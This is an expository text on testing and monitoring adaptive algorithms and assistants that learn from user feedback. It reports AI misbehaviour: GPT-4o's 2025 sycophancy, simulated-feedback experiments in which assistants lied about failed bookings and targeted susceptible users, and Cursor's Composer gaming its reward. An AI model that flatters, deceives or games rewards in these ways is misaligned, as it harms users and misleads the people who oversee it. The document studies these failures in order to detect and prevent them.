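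### Applying the result to a later version

Reddit changed its ranking algorithm shortly after Matias began collecting data, so he excluded the earlier discussions from his analysis. His result still describes only Reddit's algorithm in early 2017, and he warns that it can't provide general guidance about other algorithms. An A/B test of a chat assistant has the same limit if the developer later retrains the assistant on new ratings.

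A single experiment therefore provides what Matias and Wright call context-specific knowledge. To get closer to general knowledge, the tester can repeat the experiment on several versions of the algorithm and check whether the effect stays the same. If a feed's new ranker raises harmful clicks by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points in three successive versions, a similar rise in the fourth is a reasonable forecast. If the results are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.4, their average is a poor basis for forecasting the next version.

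The tester should also record which parts of the system the result depends on. For the news feed, these could include the retraining schedule, the signals the ranker uses and the share of stories it chooses at random. If the developer changes one of them, the result may not hold for the new version, and the tester has to decide whether to run another experiment before release.

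## Testing assistants that learn from user ratings

A chat assistant can learn from its users' ratings much as a news feed learns from clicks. Users show approval by pressing a thumbs-up button or, indirectly, by keeping a line of code the assistant suggested. The developer often uses these signals to train a reward model, which predicts how likely users are to approve of an answer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users then rate the retrained assistant's answers, and the cycle repeats.

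### Why approval can differ from benefit

People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, even when the answers are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, and training then amplifies this tendency. The survey adds that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user believes.

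A slight preference in the reward model can greatly change an assistant's behaviour over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers endorse a user's false belief, and the reward model always scores those answers a little higher than honest ones. For each prompt, the developer generates four answers and trains the assistant on the highest-scoring one. At least one of the four endorses the belief 34% of the time, so an assistant that copies the chosen answers faithfully will now endorse it 34% of the time. This rises to 81% after a second round and over 99% after a third. Developers usually penalise large departures from the original model, which slows this process.

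*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons why ratings can mislead. A user may rate advice before finding out it was bad, or may not see what the assistant did on her behalf. Some people reward harmful answers on purpose. Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but the assistant usually knows nothing about the individual rater. When it talks with a user, it can learn what that person likes to hear.

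### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The company published a longer report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

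The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither report gives results for the update with individual changes removed, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

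Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague warning, and later described this as the wrong decision.

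The A/B test was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. The model would therefore probably have done well in the test whether its answers had become more useful or only more flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days exposed many people to the faulty model.

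OpenAI announced these changes to its process:

- It would treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
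- It would revise how it used feedback, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Both reports appeared within days of the rollback, so they can't show whether OpenAI kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), dated 30 July, set out to compare the company's public statements with its actions up to then. The promise to block launches is the hardest for outsiders to check. A published sycophancy score would show that OpenAI runs the test, but not that a bad score could stop a release. An outsider would need to see the limits later versions had to meet and records of any launch that a tester's warning delayed.

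### Experiments with simulated approval

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had produced much more harmful behaviour in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and tested it in four kinds of conversation. Users described problems such as addiction, asked the assistant to make a booking with a tool that always failed, wondered whether to do something risky, or asked about politics. Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process.

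Harmful behaviour emerged or increased in all four settings within a few rounds. The assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, the assistant called the plan clever.

In that experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made such users a minority in the therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. It learned to do this when a profile described the user as gullible, and also when the two groups differed only in favourite colour.

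In another version, half the users were susceptible, but the opening message didn't show which ones. The assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the rest. It had learned to target susceptible users during the conversation, but it often misjudged who they were.

Averaging over all users can hide this kind of targeting. If 2% of users are susceptible, and the assistant behaves harmfully with 75% of them and with nobody else, the overall rate of harmful behavior is 1.5%. A tester who reads 100 random conversations would have a 22% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

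Standard benchmarks were also poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful examples worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Reading the assistant's written reasoning was no more reliable as a check, because the assistant almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

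The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often the same behaviour would occur with real users. The researchers acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic, such as the one where risky choices always turned out well. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. In the 2026 experiment on partisan feedback described earlier, synthetic approval also moved models towards their raters' politics.

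### Training on real users' reactions

Researchers at Meta have tried this kind of training on real users and reported the results themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They gave this reward different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting assistants in a live A/B test:

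| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in offline helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

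The reward model predicted approval very well, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues warn that on its own it would mainly capture positive tone. Only about 0.1% of messages get a Love reaction, and these cluster in certain kinds of conversation. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be especially vulnerable to bad advice.

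*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences because user signals were noisy. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the 12th version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less.

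The team now treats a preference rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement recovered, though three versions are too few to establish where the limit should be. The check detected a version that failed to increase engagement, but it might miss one that increased engagement by making lonely people dependent on the assistant.

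Measuring more kinds of behaviour could help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction, which the paper claims makes it possible to diagnose exploits of the reward. For instance, a developer might see that an answer gets a heart now but makes the user less likely to return tomorrow. Long-term signals can also mislead, since users may return because they have become dependent on the assistant.

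### Coding assistants that update every few hours

Cursor, a code editor, updates some of its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with two co-authors. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

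0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit would be fewer unwanted suggestions. Acceptance also doesn't show that the code was correct.

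*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking it with automated tests. In Cursor's own A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

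Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made a broken tool call, such as an invalid request to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

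Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent fails them. This is convincing for the two exploits they report, which both left work undone, but less so for flaws that users like or can't see. Many users welcomed GPT-4o's flattery in the A/B test, and a programmer might be satisfied for months with code that has a security hole.

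### A release test

The release test needs measures that don't depend on the user's approval. To measure agreement with false claims, the tester can write 400 false statements and ask about each one twice, once neutrally and once as a user who believes it. Suppose the old version endorses 5% of them when asked neutrally and 9% when the user claims to believe them, while the new version endorses 5% and 15%. The effect of the user's belief has grown from 4 percentage points to 10, although the model's knowledge seems unchanged. The tester should also include true statements, because otherwise an assistant that contradicted everyone would pass. She also needs conversations in which a user wants support for a bad decision, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, because the GPT-4o update did more than endorse false claims.

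The tester can use the ratings to decide what else to look for. Nie and colleagues compare how often features such as emojis and stock phrases appear in preferred and rejected answers. The same comparison on Han and colleagues' data would have singled out "bye" before training began. The tester can then count such features in the answers of each new version of the assistant.

The tester should give the assistant the same request with different user profiles, memories and earlier messages, and report every result by type of user. If she simulates 200 unusually trusting users, a 75% rate of harmful answers among them would be obvious. But the favourite-colour experiment shows that she can't list every relevant characteristic in advance, so someone should also read a sample of the highest-rated conversations from the training data. Usually only the developer can provide that sample.

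The test has to cover several rounds of updates. In the earlier example with four answers per prompt, if the limit were 40%, the assistant would pass after the first round, at 34%, and fail after the second, at 81%. The tester can run the developer's actual training process for ten rounds on simulated users, under several assumptions about what those users approve of.

Testers should compare each version with a frozen model from before the training on ratings, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose a new version passes if the share of false claims it endorses is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. A system that updates every five hours releases about 34 versions a week, so that share could rise by almost 7 points in a week even if every version passed. Comparing with the frozen model also avoids the interference described earlier.

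A reward model is a poor judge for these comparisons because it goes out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches. A fixed list of false claims with human-checked answers will stay useful longer.

Finally, expert testers need the authority to stop a launch until someone has turned their objection into a specific test and run it. For GPT-4o, that test could have measured whether the odd tone came with more agreement. Testers should write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, so that they don't dismiss a vague worry because the results are good. Giving every tester a permanent veto would block too many harmless releases. If ten testers each object to 5% of harmless releases, independently of one another, about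 40% of harmless releases will get at least one objection.

Testers can't try every version by hand when a new one appears every five hours, but they could examine one a week. They could also have the authority to halt updates and restore the frozen model while they investigate.

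## Monitoring and auditing after release

Testers who examine one version a week can't see what happens between those versions, and no release test covers a harm that takes months to build up. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the harm after release and needs records that help explain any change.

### What the operator should keep

Suppose the share of a news feed's users who see harmful stories rises from 2% to 3% over a year. The feed's own learning could be responsible, or an election could. These records help to separate the two:

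| Record | Example for a news feed | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log of outputs and actions | Each story shown, its position, the model version, the probability of showing it and what the user did | What did the system do, and how did people respond? |
| Randomised traffic | One story in 100, chosen at random | How do people respond to stories the model would not have picked? |
| Holdout | 5% of users on the old ranker, which learns only from them | What would have happened without the new ranker? |
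| Frozen reference model | January's model, run on today's requests without showing anyone the results | Has the model changed, or only the requests? |
| Dated versions | The model, settings and training data for each release | What changed before the rise, and what can the operator restore? |

If harmful stories increase just as much in the holdout, the election is the more likely cause, although the new ranker's effect on publishers would also reach the holdout. If they increase only outside the holdout, the new ranker is probably responsible, and the frozen model can help show how. If January's model would choose far fewer harmful stories for today's users than the current model does, retraining has changed the ranking. If both models would choose about the same number, the readers have probably changed.

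Randomising a small share of traffic changes little of what users see. A feed that shows 20 stories a day to each of 50,000 users, and fills 1% of those slots at random, produces 10,000 random showings a day. The tester can use these to update her estimate of how strongly people respond. The operator should exclude stories that break its rules from the random draw.

Outsiders also need dated versions of a system. Ionescu and colleagues point out that systems change so often that it can be unclear which version an evaluation covers. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites an analysis of TikTok's compliance audit. The auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its system during the evaluation period.

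### Setting the alarm

Suppose the operator measures harm among 50,000 users each week. The rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points, or ten people, each week. The weekly figure also varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/50,000), or 0.063 percentage points. A common alarm limit is three standard errors, or 0.19 points here.

If the operator compares each week with the original 2%, the true rate crosses the limit in week 10, though random error will often set off the alarm a week or two sooner. If the operator instead compares each week with the previous one, both figures contain random error, so the limit rises to 0.27 points. The true rate changes by only 0.02 points a week, so the alarm has about a 0.3% chance of going off in any given week. It would probably not go off for a year, while the rate climbed past 3%.

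A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects slow changes sooner by adding up small excesses. Each week, the operator updates a running total:

new total = old total + this week's rate − baseline − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. With an allowance of 0.03 points and a limit of 0.30, false alarms are about as rare as with the fixed limit (roughly one every 12 years, compared with one every 14). If the measurements match the true rate, the alarm goes off in week 7:

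| Week | Rise above 2% (points) | Running total (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

By then there have been 280 extra cases of harm, compared with 550 by week 10.

The chart needs an accurate baseline. If the operator uses a single week as the baseline and that week happens to be 0.06 points too low, the total will grow by about 0.03 points a week and set off a false alarm after about ten weeks. Averaging several months of data from before the release makes this less likely. Tracking many groups also produces more false alarms. With 100 separate groups, the fixed limit would set off one about every seven weeks.

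A holdout is too small to make a good alarm for slow changes. If it had 5,000 users, the gap between them and everyone else would have to reach 0.62 points to trigger an alarm, which would take about 32 weeks. The holdout is more useful for investigating an alarm that the main chart has already raised.

### Stopping the loop

When monitoring triggers an alarm, the operator can freeze learning, which keeps the current model in use but stops it from learning further from its own effects. The operator can also roll back to an older version. If it doesn't yet know which version caused the problem, it can slow distribution, for example by limiting how many people see a new story in its first hour.

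A rollback alone may only delay the problem. In the video example with a sensitivity of 0.5, suppose the app has settled at 20 minutes of late-night viewing and the operator restores the version that predicted 10. If retraining continues as before, the predictions will climb back towards 20. The operator has to keep retraining paused until it has changed the cause, which here is the rule for sending notifications. It also has to decide whether to include data from the harmful period in the next training set.

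Matias and Wright describe the "circuit breakers" used in stock markets, where authorities monitor trading and temporarily limit or halt it when they see signs of volatile feedback. These rules can slow a feedback loop before anyone understands it. If a story's audience doubles every ten minutes, a feed could similarly stop recommending it until a person has looked at it. But a rule based only on speed could also have held back the Black Lives Matter hashtags in 2020. Matias and Wright also mention governments that shut down the internet during elections when they expect violence or opposition, a practice that human rights advocates widely criticise. An operator with a circuit breaker should therefore publish its trigger in advance, limit the length of each pause and record every use.

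Some harms remain after a rollback. In the 2023 experiment on X, people kept following activists after the researchers switched the algorithm off. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o couldn't reverse decisions that flattered users had already made. Text that a faulty model wrote may stay on the web, where later models will train on it. The operator can repair some of the damage by correcting records and contacting the people affected, if it has logged who they are. For irreparable harms, a lower alarm limit is worth the extra false alarms.

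### Auditing without the operator's help

Outside auditors usually see only what users see. They can run scripted accounts, ask real users to donate their data, or let AI agents browse as users. With the browser extensions described earlier, they can also change what consenting users see.

Suppose a scripted account watches every diet video to the end, skips everything else and never searches. Diet videos rise from 5% of its feed to 40% in a month, but stay at 5% for a second account that watches videos at random. The auditor can attribute the difference to the algorithm's response to the script, but she can't tell how many teenagers watch this way. Stravato Emes also warns that small differences in session length or in the content used to start an account can lead researchers to materially different conclusions.

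Donated data show what happened to real people. EU data protection law lets people request the records a company holds about them, which they can then give to researchers. A donor's log might show that diet videos rose from 5% to 40% of what she watched. But she may have searched for them, so the log alone can't show how much of the rise was due to the algorithm. Donated records are also often incomplete. Stravato Emes reports that TikTok's data packages list links and times but don't include the videos, so when a link expires, researchers can no longer tell what the person saw. An auditor could use donated logs to write more realistic scripts, then test how the algorithm responds to them.

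AI agents can behave more flexibly than a script while the auditor still controls who they are. In the audit of X described earlier, Morosini and colleagues used GPT-4o to run accounts with 14 different personas. Each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes a day. Half were on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first. The researchers logged over 200,000 views of posts and compared the two feeds:

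| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

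*Could be due to chance.

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Because each account used both feeds, differences between accounts can't explain the overall result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since the For You feed also includes posts from people the account doesn't follow. X also influenced the Following feed, because the agents first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions.

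GPT-4o's choices also affected what X showed the accounts, and its instructions nudged it to react to at least one post in five. The effect sizes therefore apply to new accounts run by GPT-4o around an election, and could differ for established users. They are also averages over 24 days, so they don't show whether the gap grew as X learned from each account. An auditor could study this feedback loop by plotting the gap day by day.

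The team also measured how X responded to the age, gender or location that an account showed. Averaged across personas, two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. X's response to these details therefore probably depends on the type of user, but the study can't reliably identify which users are affected.

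### Access to platform data in the EU

An audit through accounts or donations covers a tiny share of a platform's users. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of services covered by these rules in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI platforms (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

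*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get platform data. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, they ask the platform for public data, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, they apply through a national regulator for non-public data. In both cases, they must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and need them to study systemic risks in the EU. The non-public data matter more for studying feedback loops, because public posts don't show what the platform recommended to whom.

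Even public data have been hard to get. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It found that X accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). The access it did offer matched a commercial service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data until 30 June, for research before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue.

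On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, to process applications faster and to make its data interface free. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) points out that X had granted none of its applicants in a researcher-run tracker direct access. Researchers will have to submit new applications to find out whether X keeps its promises.

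The route to non-public data is newer and slower. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides on applications for their data. If it approves one, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, enter mediation or go to court. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson written after the regulator published guidance in February 2026, the regulator had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application.

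Researchers who have access to platform data may still get an incomplete set. Stravato Emes cites findings that research interfaces omit about half the content that Instagram shows on its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Between 18% and 23% of posts become inaccessible within weeks, and Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete content that the platforms later remove. Harmful posts are presumably more likely to disappear, so a study that starts late could underestimate the harm. Researchers also need surveys or other records to learn how the content affected people, because platform data can't show this. The platforms' annual risk assessments are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as lengthy and often hard to understand.

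### The Chicago police list

Missing records left a basic question about a feedback loop in Chicago unanswered. In 2012, the city's police department began using software to predict who would be involved in a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of its Strategic Subjects List, which used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. The software counted how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims, and made a second count for those co-arrestees' own co-arrestees. It gave more weight to recent arrests.

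The plan was to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district, plus everyone with the maximum score. Headquarters staff then changed the list using other intelligence, and the final version of March 2013 had 426 names. District commanders received almost no guidance on how to use it. At the management meetings that the researchers observed, commanders never mentioned the list in 69% of their presentations. In most districts, commanders probably only told officers to make more contact with the people on it.

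The department was unwilling to choose people at random, so Saunders and colleagues looked for a comparison group among 17,754 others with links to homicide victims. Headquarters had left some high-scoring people off the list, which made a comparison possible. The researchers gave more weight to people who resembled those on the list in age, race, arrest history and risk score. Over the next year, they found:

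| Outcome | People on the list, compared with similar people |
|---|---|
| Killed or shot | No clear difference |
| At least one contact card, which records an encounter with police | Odds 48% higher |
| Arrested for any reason | Odds 22% higher, which could be due to chance |
| Arrested for a shooting | Odds 2.9 times as high |

The city's homicide rate was already falling, and the list didn't make it fall faster. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list. The result for shooting arrests is based on nine people on the list and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that officers searched the list for suspects after shootings, which could explain the difference. Headquarters may also have chosen people for reasons missing from the data.

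Matias and Wright cite this study as evidence of a spiral in which police contact moved people up the list, which led to more contact. But Saunders and colleagues measured only whether the list affected contact, not whether contact raised anyone's later score. Under the first version, an ordinary street stop couldn't have raised a score, because the formula counted only arrests in which the person was arrested with someone else. The urn model shows only that a runaway loop of this kind is possible.

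The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that by July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, including everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation. Version 5 used arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, so an arrest prompted by the list could have raised a person's score, which makes the spiral more plausible for later versions. However, the department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not have changed them in that period. Neither the department nor RAND, the research organisation where Saunders and colleagues worked, evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department said it was already using version 5.

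The inspector general also found that any officer could see the scores, and that the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received them. One commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, although only 16% were confirmed as members in police data. People officially warned because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had never been convicted.

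The list's role in the 2017 detention of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez is also uncertain. Matias and Wright report that immigration agents detained him after police added him to the list because he had been injured in a drive-by shooting, and that his only encounters with police had been random stops. But the inspector general found that victims without an arrest did not receive a score, so his name may have come from another police database.

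The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. Matias and Wright credit the closure to lawsuits, research and public pressure. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had no plan to sustain the models and in August still had not received the algorithm from the university that built it. The office recommended removing the scores from police databases, rewriting orders that mentioned them and ending other agencies' access, including indirect access through emails. Officers had been writing scores into arrest reports since 2015, and the scores in those reports would be harder to remove.

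To test for a feedback loop, the department could have saved every set of scores, recorded which contacts officers made because of the list, and left a random sample of high-scoring people off it. If scores then rose faster among the people on the list than among those left off, that would have been good evidence of a loop.

### Forecasting surges from live data

Most monitoring detects a harm only after it has begun, but Matias and his team at Cornell University are trying to forecast sudden surges in collective behaviour. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Monitoring, Forecasting, and Intervening on Feedback Loops in Human-Algorithm Behavior* describes the project, which has a $530,000 grant and runs from September 2024 to September 2027. It gives the example of Newtown, Connecticut, where gifts from over half a million people overwhelmed the town after a tragedy, possibly because Facebook's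 algorithms amplified people's compassion.

The team plans to monitor recommender systems that online communities suspect of driving harassment, and to forecast both the harassment and helpful responses to it. It will also develop ways for communities on Reddit, Wikipedia and elsewhere to manage the effects. The foundation's description includes no results, so it isn't evidence that such forecasts work.

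Rare surges are hard to forecast usefully. Suppose a community has a surge of harassment on 1% of days, and a forecaster predicts 80% of the surges while raising a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it will raise about 58 alarms, only eight of them before a surge. That may be accurate enough to justify putting an extra moderator on duty, but not closing the community to newcomers.

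The tester should keep a record of how often her forecasts come true, including the ones she made before release. If she makes 20 independent forecasts with 80% confidence, about 16 should come true. If only 10 do, she has almost certainly been overconfident, since well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time.

A successful response can make a good forecast look wrong, as with the collision alarm. To find out whether the forecast or the response is working, moderators could respond to a random half of the alarms. If surges follow 14% of the alarms they leave unanswered and 5% of those they answer, the response probably helps, although it would take several hundred alarms to be confident. Leaving alarms unanswered is justified only while nobody knows whether the response works.

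## Making and judging a safety claim

The developer of an adaptive algorithm has to make safety claims about versions that don't exist yet. A claim about only the current version can work for a product released once a year, but for a coding assistant that updates every five hours, it would be out of date before anyone had checked it. Usually the most the developer can claim is that a particular harm will stay below a limit, for certain users and until a certain date, provided that the system changes only in ways she has described.

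A safety case sets out a claim of this kind with the argument and evidence for it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as car manufacturing and healthcare. They think researchers on advanced AI often misunderstand the method by treating a model as safe to release if tests after development find nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the case rubber-stamps a finished product.

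According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", and he believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will presumably look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this method. Setting the harm measure and its limit before testing is a precaution that takes less work.

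### A safety case for a news feed

Suppose an operator wants to release a new ranker on 1 January for a news feed with 10 million adult users. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the people who used the feed in December, no more than 2.6% will see a harmful story in an average week of any month |
| Scope and expiry | The phone app in one country, until 30 June |
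| Permitted changes | Nightly retraining on clicks and reading time, with the same training method and 1% of stories chosen at random |
| Evidence | Under the old ranker, the share was 2%. In a two-month A/B test with separate training data, the new one raised it by 0.10 percentage points in the first month and 0.17 in the second, each with a margin of error of 0.02 |
| Assumption about users (weakest link) | At most 90% of one month's rise carries over into the next |
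| Events that void the case | A new training signal, a national election, the admission of under-18s, a week without measurements, or the loss of a tenth of December's users |

The argument that connects the evidence to the claim is that the ranker does little harm at first and that feedback is too weak to push the harm past the limit before July. Each month's rise is 0.1 points plus whatever carries over from the month before. Two values for the carry-over give these forecasts:

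| Carry-over | February | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.15% | 2.20% | 2.20% |
| 90% | 2.19% | 2.47% | 2.72% |

The A/B test measured 2.17% in its second month, which fits the forecasts in both rows. Both forecasts satisfy the claim until June, but only the first would satisfy it for a whole year. The expiry date therefore makes the claim defensible even though the operator doesn't know which forecast is right. By April the forecasts differ by about 0.16 points, so the operator should have a better estimate before it has to renew the case.

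The assumption about users is the weakest because a two-month test can't show what readers will do in the fifth month. If they develop a taste for harmful stories and the carry-over rises to 120% starting in March, the share will reach 2.69% in May. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends connecting every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid, which would at least let a reviewer see this gap. It also points out that a small update may require only local reassessment, while a deeper change can invalidate several claims at once.

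### Freezing the model

The simplest way to keep a claim valid is to freeze the model and assess each new version separately. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that most industry-specific safety standards already require systems to be retested and recertified after changes. Its committee also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is broadly used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate accidents afterwards.

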